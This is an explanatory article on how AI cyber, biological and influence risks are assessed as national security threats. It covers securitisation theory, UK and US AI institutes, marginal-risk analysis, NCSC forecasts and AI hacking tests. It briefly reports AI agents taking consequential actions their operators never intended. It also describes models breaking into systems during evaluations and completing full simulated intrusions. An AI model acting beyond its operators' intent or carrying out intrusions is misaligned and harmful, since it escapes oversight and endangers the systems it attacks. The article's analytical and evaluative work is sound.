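# AI as a national security threat: how cyber, biological and influence risks are assessed, and whether they are overstated

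## What does it mean to treat AI as a national security threat?

Treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security threat means seeing the risks of its misuse mainly as dangers to the state, and making defence, intelligence and security bodies responsible for them. AI became a national security matter in the 2020s, as general-purpose models gained the ability to write software, answer technical questions in biology and produce convincing text, speech and video. Governments worry chiefly about three kinds of misuse: breaking into computer systems, making biological weapons and running propaganda campaigns. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

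AI risks can also be treated as matters of product safety, rights or ethics. If a program clones voices, a product-safety regulator would ask whether it works as sold and whether it harms buyers. A rights lawyer would ask whether the people whose voices it copies had agreed. An ethicist might ask whether anyone should sell it at all. A security official would ask who could use it against the country, for example by phoning a power-station engineer in the voice of the engineer's boss. These approaches consider different victims and put different offices in charge. They also differ in how much evidence is public, since intelligence agencies publish very little, whereas a car-safety agency publishes its crash tests.

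People who work on AI policy often talk past each other for this reason. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists think tank, describes economic officials who think about productivity, experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity who ask how AI changes the barriers to misuse, and civil society groups that care about accountability, labour and civil rights.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at Texas Law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that regulators should concentrate on abilities that let people do harm that was once impossible, or possible only for a few well-funded actors. These include helping to design pathogens and carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. He leaves out bias and AI-made media because he thinks existing law can handle them with modest changes. Frazier admits that privacy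 is harder to classify. A model that infers an illness from someone's search queries creates personal data that nobody agreed to share, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a new kind of harm or an old one made worse. Deciding what counts as a security matter is therefore partly a judgement.

### Who declares the threat and who accepts it

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a theory around that judgement in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the leading text of the Copenhagen School. They studied securitisation, the process by which people come to accept a matter as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, whereas traditional security studies looked at material things such as military strength. Securitisation begins when someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something worth protecting. Theorists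 call the speaker the securitising actor and the thing under threat the referent object, which is often the state. The declaration succeeds only if an audience accepts it, whether that is the public, a parliament or a room of officials. Acceptance can lead to steps that normal politics would resist, such as emergency powers or secrecy.

Treating an issue as a security threat does not measure how dangerous it is. Zwitter and de Wilde pointed out that road accidents killed about 150,000 people a year across 56 countries, while terrorists killed an average of 5,312 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, yet terrorism topped the security agenda. Persuading people to treat an issue as a security threat is therefore weak evidence that the threat is large, but it is no evidence that the threat is small. The writer Anatol Lieven has complained that governments do far too little to treat climate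 change as a security threat, and he wants generals to speak about it more.

AI fits securitisation theory loosely. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the UK's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in September that frontier models were advancing rapidly and that the ability to secure and control them had to advance too. He pointed to several incidents over the summer in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. The statement therefore had an actor, a danger and an audience. But it opened with economic growth, medicine and public services, which would be an odd start for an attempt to suspend normal politics, and what followed in Britain over the next two months was mostly budgets and appointments. The Paris School, a later group of theorists, describes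 this better. They argue that securitisation also happens through routine, as agencies absorb a subject piece by piece without anyone proclaiming an emergency.

The United States' handling of its AI testing rules is closer to an exceptional measure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. In September it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore could not read the rules for tests meant to protect it, though governments also withhold documents for more ordinary reasons than security.

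### From safety institutes to security institutes

The change of framing shows in the names of two government bodies. In November 2023, when the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the US both announced AI Safety Institutes to study frontier models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI). That month Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at a summit in Paris that Frazier reads as the end of American interest in "AI safety" and the start of "AI security" as the dominant story. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

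Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its tasks include evaluating risks to "national security and public safety", and it employs more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million (about $161 million), along with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The accompanying statement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, said that AI would bring economic benefits only if the country was "resilient to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". AISI also has close ties to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that its new vice-chair is also Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. But AISI remains a research organisation, and Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes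 it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Some experts quoted by Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, call the term more aspirational than accurate. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. A new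 test of chemistry risks appeared in October, but the company Scale published it, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Control of the centre is also moving. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and funding. In either case, the centre's name is a poor guide to how much testing it does.

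### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Whoever does the testing needs some way to turn "this model can do X" into a statement about danger. The Federation of American Scientists use a formula long familiar in national security work:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, in software, institutions or the way people work with machines. Consequence is the harm that results, from casualties to a lasting loss of trust. Risk is the product of the three, so if any one is zero, the risk is zero. A powerful hacking tool that nobody wants to use, for example, poses no risk of attack. Moderate increases can also compound. If AI raised each term by half, the risk would more than triple. The think tank is concerned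 that AI may raise all three, since it can strengthen attackers, add opaque complexity to the systems they attack and shorten the time defenders have to respond.

The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because intent has no unit of measurement and the terms affect one another. Attackers look for weak targets, for example, and move on when a target's defenses improve. The formula also assumes that someone intends harm, but no hostile human was involved in the incidents Narayan described to Parliament. In those cases the weakness was poor control of an AI agent, and the agent itself became the threat. Most official concern about cyber, biological and influence risks still starts from a person or state with bad intentions, and for those cases it helps to expand the formula into a longer chain.

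The chain starts with capability, meaning what a model can do under favourable conditions. Next is access, meaning whether the people in question can get hold of the model and whether it will work for them. A company can refuse or ban customers of the best closed models, but that protection doesn't last long. When the AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it found that recent open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Then comes uplift, which is how much better an actor does with the AI system than with the tools already available. Uplift depends on the actor as much as on the model. A program that writes competent attack code may greatly increase what a novice can do and add nothing for a state agency whose staff already write better code.

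The next link after uplift is intent, since somebody has to want to cause harm. The third is use, which means an attempt against an actual target. The last is harm, and its extent depends on the target's defences and what they protect. A warning about AI usually rests on evidence about one or two links in this chain and an assumption about the rest.

### Marginal risk

Uplift compares what an attacker can do with and without AI. Marginal risk is the risk to society that an AI system adds beyond what existing technology already allows, after counting defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its method for judging open-weight models on marginal risk, and the method works for closed models too. In the paper's biology example, open models can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information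 is already on the internet. Two researchers can agree on both facts and still reach opposite conclusions if one measures the total risk and the other measures only the risk that AI adds.

The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone hacker and a state agency would go about it differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Phishing, propaganda and attacks on infrastructure are all older than language models.
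3. Describe the defences already in place, both technical (spam filters) and legal (bans on distributing certain images).
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk to this picture. Some supposed additions disappear here, such as a model that repeats what is on Wikipedia, or a phishing email that filters catch whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, sometimes with the help of AI.
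6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. The studies of spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one person), cyberattacks, disinformation and biological risk all left out the step of providing evidence of marginal risk. These fields now dominate national security discussion of AI. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study can still be correct in what it covers. But it cannot show by itself that the models made society less safe.

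Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own. In the first, the automated search for vulnerabilities (software flaws that let someone misuse a system), they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on systems they knew better, and nobody had evidence of criminals succeeding with open models. In the second, sexual imagery made from photographs of real people without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models could be tuned to a particular person, ran on a laptop or phone, and needed no skill once someone had shared the tuned version. There were already real victims, and defences looked hard to build.

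This result is in tension with Frazier's rule. Frazier lists machines that find software flaws by themselves as a real leap, but would leave fake sexual images to existing law because they look like an old harm made easier. Yet in early 2024, the measured marginal risk from AI was larger for fake sexual images. Because novelty and marginal risk differ, a government that ranks threats by novelty will sometimes get the order wrong.

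The low score for vulnerability search rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Narayan told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the latest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows about twelvefold in eighteen months. The assumption therefore needs checking again, and a 2024 finding of low marginal risk cannot settle an argument in 2026.

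Kapoor and colleagues describe other limits of the method. It does not include a comparison of the benefits of releasing a model with the risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release one. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### What "overstated" can mean

Critics who call an AI threat overstated may be making any of four complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

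People who call these risks overstated may mean that a model cannot do what its maker or a minister says it can. Testing the model can settle this, at least for the tasks tested. Or they may accept that the model has the ability but deny that it adds much, because a search engine or a free hacking tool would serve as well. Settling this requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only the older tools, since testing the model alone doesn't show how much it adds.

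Another complaint is that an attack is unlikely. The model might help a terrorist a great deal, but few terrorists may want to use it, or they may prefer methods they already know. Records of past incidents help test this claim, but the most skilful covert operations are the least likely to appear in them. Finally, people may use AI for harm but do only modest damage, because defences hold or victims recover. Testing that claim requires figures on losses, which arrive late.

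A warning can be right about capability but wrong about damage, and it can understate either. The camps in the wider AI debate tend to disagree about different questions, so evidence that persuades one may not persuade another. People who hold what the Federation of American Scientists calls the "mirage" view see today's AI discourse as hype, so they start by disputing claims about capability. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" accept that it is powerful and argue about how it spreads and how well institutions manage it.

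### One phishing campaign, with invented numbers

An AI model's capability can increase by a very different amount from the harm it causes, as the following example, in which all figures are invented, illustrates. A criminal group sends 100,000 phishing emails a month, which try to trick people into giving up their passwords. The group switches from stock templates to a model that writes a different, well-judged message for each recipient, and the share of readers who fall for the emails rises from 1% to 5%. Measured only by persuasion, the model is five times as effective as the templates.

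What happens next depends on defenses outside the model. In one scenario, email filters judge messages by the sender's address and links, so better prose doesn't help the messages get through, and employers respond to the campaign by tightening their login checks. In another, the filters look for thousands of identical messages, which the group no longer sends, and employers leave their login checks unchanged.

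| Invented figures, per month | Old templates | AI, strong defences | AI, weak defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Emails that reach an inbox | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (1%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| People who give up a password | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) | 200 (5%) |
| Accounts the group gets into | 2 (20%) | 3 (6%) | 40 (20%) |
| Loss at £5,000 per account | £10,000 | £15,000 | £200,000 |

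The model and the messages are the same in both AI columns, but the campaign costs its victims an extra £5,000 a month against strong defences and an extra £190,000 against weak ones. A newspaper that reported "AI makes phishing five times more effective" would be right about persuasion in both cases, but would greatly overstate the increase in losses under strong defences and greatly understate it under weak ones. The increase also depends on intent, since it would be zero if the group were content with its templates and never switched to AI. The £15,000 figure slightly understates the cost under strong defences because it leaves out the money spent on tighter login checks, which should be counted as part of the model's effect.

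These thefts are crimes, but they become a matter of national security when a stolen account belongs to someone who can shut down a hospital network or a power line. In that case, £5,000 is the wrong measure of the loss. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that one account in a hundred is of this kind. The chance of stealing at least one in a month is then about 2% with two stolen accounts, 3% with three and 33% with forty.

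## How do governments assess the threat?

Governments mostly assess the threat from AI by asking intelligence analysts to forecast it in words. Britain's forecasts about hacking are good ones to check because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three, and all or most of the period covered by each of the first two has passed. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* came out in November 2026 and has projections to 2028.

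### How analysts build an assessment

In 2024 the analysts excluded attacks on AI tools themselves and assumed that no breakthrough towards "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at large, would come within two years. In 2025 they excluded influence operations, which are coordinated and usually disguised efforts to change what a public believes or does. These limits are sensible for an agency that protects computers, but a hurried reader can easily assume that an assessment of hacking with AI covers the threats from AI in general.

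Then they gather evidence. The NCSC says it draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. When the minister Pat McFadden launched the second assessment, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported, but it declassified only the conclusions. Neither of the first two assessments cites evidence for any particular judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether one rests on an intercepted message, a dozen real break-ins or a security company's sales material. The government has a decent reason to withhold the evidence, since publication could show a hostile state how Britain watches it. But readers have to take the judgements on trust, which makes the assessments' track record matter more.

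The analysts also rank attackers by skill, and in 2024 they used three tiers. The top tier was highly capable states. The middle tier was other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised criminals. The bottom tier was opportunistic criminals, less-skilled hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. For each tier, the NCSC judged how much uplift AI would give at each stage of an attack over the following two years. It graded the uplift in words, which are shown in the table as numbers that indicate only their order: 0 for none, 1 for "minimal", 2 for "moderate", 3 for plain "uplift" and 4 for "significant".

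| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, commercial suppliers, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tricking people and stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tools (malicious software and exploits) | No grade, only a "realistic possibility" | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
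| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the NCSC's scale, "moderate uplift" ranks below plain "uplift". The grades measure how much an attacker's skill improves, not the level it reaches. The NCSC noted that novices start from a low base in phishing and tools, so a novice who improves a great deal at phishing may still be much worse at it than a state hacker who improves a little.

In the row on tools, the analysts thought AI could produce malicious software (malware) that gets past security filters only if someone trained it on good examples of working exploits. They saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough of these examples. Everyone else would be limited to using AI to speed up existing work.

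### What "likely" means

Most of the judgements also include a probability expressed in words, which people can interpret very differently. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility" for an attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British analysts now use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for their profession. American agencies have their own scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

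| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

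Several of these terms mean something different in conversation. "Realistic possibility" sounds remote but means nearly even odds, and something "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten. In American assessments, "unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 45%, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility".

The yardstick expresses how likely a statement is to be true, but not how large an effect will be. If analysts write that AI will almost certainly increase the volume of attacks, they will be right whether attacks rise by 1% or by 500%. Many of the NCSC's main judgements give a high likelihood but no size. Four of the eight key judgements in the 2024 assessment contain "almost certainly", as do five of the six in the 2025 one. One of those five is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, and it is hard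 to imagine what would prove that wrong.

### The 2024 forecasts

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It would do so by improving existing methods, above all those for researching and tricking victims. More sophisticated uses were highly likely to be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money, and the more advanced of these uses were unlikely to appear before 2025. AI would also make it easier for novices to get into accounts and devices. This would likely add to ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a victim's data or systems and demand payment.

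The judgement about existing methods has held up best. HSToday reported that the NCSC's 2025 annual review found attackers were using AI to enhance the tactics they already had. This was still true in November 2026, when the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

The judgement about novices also looks accurate. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker had little skill but used several commercial AI services to launch it, and got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. This is almost exactly what the bottom tier of the table predicts, though the case came to light a month after the two-year period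 ended.

Nobody can check the judgement on volume and impact, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without AI. The nearest public measure is the number of "nationally significant" incidents that the NCSC handles. It rose from 89 to 204 in the year to September 2025, according to The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*, then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Only the rise fits the forecast. The NCSC seems to have had less doubt about AI's effect, since its annual review of December 2024 presented it as a fact that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks (NCSC, 2024).

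The 2024 analysts' reasoning about who could make advanced use of AI has dated badly. They pictured attackers training their own models on hoarded data, so they saw data and expertise as the main barriers. By November 2026 the NCSC was describing attackers who combined ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models". General-purpose models had become good enough at hacking that attackers could skip the training. The 2024 analysts did see a realistic possibility, which on their scale means close to even odds, that the barriers would matter less as better models spread.

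### The forecast on fully automated attacks

The NCSC's second assessment judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion more effective, which would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. AI was also highly likely to bring hacking tools to more states and criminals. A "digital divide" would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with these threats and a large proportion that did not. If defences lagged, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The NCSC also judged that the most significant development was highly likely to be the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and build exploits for them.

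That last judgement was sound. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

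The forecast about frequency therefore looks too high for its first full year, at least by the agency's own counts. The number of the most serious incidents fell, and so did the total that the NCSC handled, from 429 (the figure recorded by POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology) to 337. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The total could still stay flat if criminals who would have attacked anyway are simply changing their tools.

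One judgement in the 2025 assessment was specific enough to be proved wrong. The judgement was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance.

Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The models needed little human direction. That autumn, organisations in several sectors reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents work through the steps of a break-in. Those attacks were real, but they relied on familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. In an AI Security Institute test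 the same year, GPT-6.2 Astra completed a full break-in of a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, although the institute had planted no flaw for it to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), which describes the test, notes that nobody was defending the network.

If "development" means that the ability exists, the forecast was too low, because the ability arrived about a month before the deadline. If it means an advanced attack on a real, defended target with no human involved, these events do not show whether the forecast was right. The deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

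The NCSC has since changed its position considerably. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which, according to KBY Technologies, it told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. That includes the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025, although that assessment included the sentence "Technical surprise is likely."

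### Keeping score

A single miss does not make a bad forecaster. Things with a 30% chance happen fairly often, and an analyst who was never wrong about them would be using the wrong number. To judge forecasters properly one needs many forecasts and a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score:

$$\text{Score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the analyst gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. An analyst who gave 30% to fully automated attacks would score 0.09 if they did not happen and 0.49 if they did. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25 every time, so over dozens of forecasts a good analyst should average well below that. A simpler test is to check whether eight or nine in ten of the events rated "highly likely" happened.

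The NCSC could score its AI forecasts, because its probability terms correspond to numbers and its deadlines pass every couple of years. But it has published no such score, and the 2025 assessment "builds on" the 2024 one without checking its forecasts. If the agency scores them privately, that may help its analysts, but it doesn't help a hospital manager decide how much weight to give "highly likely".

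Scoring would also require assessors to write judgements that can be proved wrong. "AI will increase the impact of attacks" would have to become something like "losses from ransomware in Britain will be at least 20% higher in 2028 than in 2026". People could still dispute how much AI contributed to the losses, but they could check whether the losses rose.

### Ransomware on critical infrastructure by 2028

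In its November 2026 annual review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" (an 80–90% chance) that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure, such as power, water, transport or hospitals. As Constantin reported, the agency also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. It called China the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale.

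The ransomware forecast is better than most because it specifies a kind of event, but how alarming it is depends on the deadline and on what counts as AI-powered malware. "By 2028" could mean before January 2028, about 14 months after the review came out, or before the end of that year, which gives attackers nearly twice as long. The forecast would also come true much more easily if the term includes software that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help than if it covers only software that queries a model while it attacks.

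The most important missing number is the base rate, meaning how often ransomware gangs hit British infrastructure anyway. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) relays a count of more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, about 75% of them with suspected links to states. That count lumps ransomware together with spying and everything else. Suppose there will be *n* ransomware attacks on infrastructure before the deadline, and that each has the same independent chance *s* of involving AI-powered malware. The chance of at least one such attack is

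$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

To reach 85%, the middle of the "highly likely" band, *s* would have to be about 61% with two attacks, 27% with six and 9% with twenty. If there were twenty attacks, only roughly one in eleven would have to involve AI, so the forecast would mostly be a prediction about how fast criminals adopt a new tool. It would be of little use for judging marginal risk, because a gang that would have shut down a hospital with ordinary malware does no extra harm by using AI malware instead.

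Press releases and news reports also tend to omit or change the probability. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will face" in its headline and "likely" in the summary beneath it. On the yardstick, "will face" means 100% and "likely" means 55–75%, and the actual judgement lies between them.

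Sources also differ on how the NCSC rated a separate forecast, that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, gives the NCSC's June 2026 rating as "likely". According to EconoTimes, a parliamentary answer on 8 July gave it as "highly likely". The analysts may have raised their estimate within weeks, or someone may have used "likely" in its everyday sense, which the yardstick was meant to prevent.

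### Other official forms

Some official warnings give no probabilities. In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement to business leaders. The agencies expected frontier models to fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They used no yardstick terms, cited no evidence and did not explain what would count as a fundamental transformation.

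This is close to the declaration that securitisation theorists describe. But the agencies asked companies for ordinary maintenance, which meant patching faster, retiring old systems, limiting access and rehearsing for incidents. By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. The reported rise in AI-assisted attacks and the test on the simulated network came later in the autumn. So "months" looks about right for what models can do, but the evidence of what attackers have done with them arrived later and is thinner.

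The US intelligence agencies describe the main dangers to the country each year in the Annual Threat Assessment, a public report to Congress that they organise largely by adversary. In the March 2025 edition, AI features prominently in the discussion of China. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement concerns rivalry between states, whereas the NCSC tries to work out what a given attacker could do with a model. The outcome of that rivalry would not determine how many AI-assisted attacks a country suffers.

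For each risk in Britain's National Risk Register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", such as a cyberattack that cuts off electricity, and rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. This makes them spell out consequences, which the NCSC's forecasts rarely do. But the top likelihood band in the 2023 edition covers everything above 25%, so an event that the NCSC would call unlikely can share a band with one that it would call almost certain. The format also suits AI badly. The 2023 edition classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure with no single moment of crisis, and chronic risks are left off the chart of scored scenarios. Any effect of AI on cyberattacks can therefore show up only in the scores for the attacks themselves.

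The GAO's technology assessment of November 2026 is more a review of what is known than a forecast. GAO staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a meeting of experts over several days. They set out 16 policy options without recommending a particular one. One problem they report is that there are "no widely accepted evaluation criteria" for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

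This finding weakens much of the official forecasting. The NCSC graded uplift as "moderate" or "significant" in 2024 without an agreed unit of measurement, so another agency could have graded the same evidence differently. Tests such as the AI Security Institute's have since improved assessments, but they measure capability rather than uplift. The GAO's experts also complained that organisations share too little data. The GAO's own examples of AI-assisted attacks come from industry reports, so even government auditors depend partly on what companies choose to publish.

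### Which threats make the list

Officials also decide which subjects to assess, and politics affects that choice. The March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the first of President Trump's second term, opened with drug cartels and other criminal groups and did not mention climate change. At a Senate hearing, Senator Angus King asked why climate change was missing when every earlier edition he had seen had included it. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, replied that the report focused on the most direct and critical threats. The risks from climate change had not fallen in a year, so the change reflected the new administration's view of what belongs to national security.

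In 2025 the US government made more lasting cuts to its work on foreign influence. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. In August Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that her office would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had brought together intelligence on the subject, and move its core work elsewhere.

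The administration argued that such offices wasted money, duplicated one another and had drifted into policing what Americans say. The last complaint is serious, because a government office that labels foreign propaganda will sooner or later label something that citizens sincerely believe. But it is an objection to how governments monitor the threat, and the threat had not gone away. The same 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, published during these closures, still included the judgement that Russia would continue its influence campaigns.

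If American officials report fewer AI-made influence campaigns after 2025, that will be poor evidence that there were fewer, because closing an office removes people who would have noticed them. The FBI task force used to warn social media companies about accounts it linked to foreign governments, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center coordinated public updates on foreign interference before the 2024 election.

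## What do tests of AI hacking ability show?

Hacking is the easiest of the three risks to test directly, because an evaluator can build a computer network, let a model attack it and count how often the model gets in. Equivalent tests for the other two risks would require releasing a pathogen or staging a national election. AISI has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023.

Evaluators use three kinds of test. The least realistic are isolated puzzles. Tasks for which evaluators know how long a human takes are more realistic, and let them compare a model with an expert. The most realistic are cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

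### Isolated puzzles

In a puzzle, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one small system. Security professionals have long competed at such puzzles in contests called "capture the flag". AISI has 96 of these puzzles and uses 70 to compare models over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups the 70 by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten.

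Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but models soon become too capable for them. gentic.news reported that in AISI's tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert puzzles, up from 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 100% on ExploitBench, another set of hacking tasks. The same model scored 39% when OpenAI ran a version of the test rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have partly memorized the answers to the older ones from its training data. Either way, the 100% score overstates how well the model handles new flaws. It also leaves no room to measure later progress.

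Puzzles can also make two very different models look alike. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model scored 100% on isolated network-attack tasks and the older one scored 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the scores were 100% and 85%. The models differed far more on AISI's hardest range, which tests a complete attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any.

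### Timing models against human experts

A percentage score depends on which puzzles are in the set. To get a measure that is meaningful outside that set, evaluators measure or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then calculate the length of task the model can complete at a chosen success rate, called its time horizon. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The tasks are still self-contained puzzles, so timing them makes the results easier to interpret but doesn't make the test more like a real attack.

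Suppose an evaluator gives a model forty tasks, ten of each length, with these invented results:

| Time an expert needs | Tasks the model solves | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 9 of 10 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 20% |

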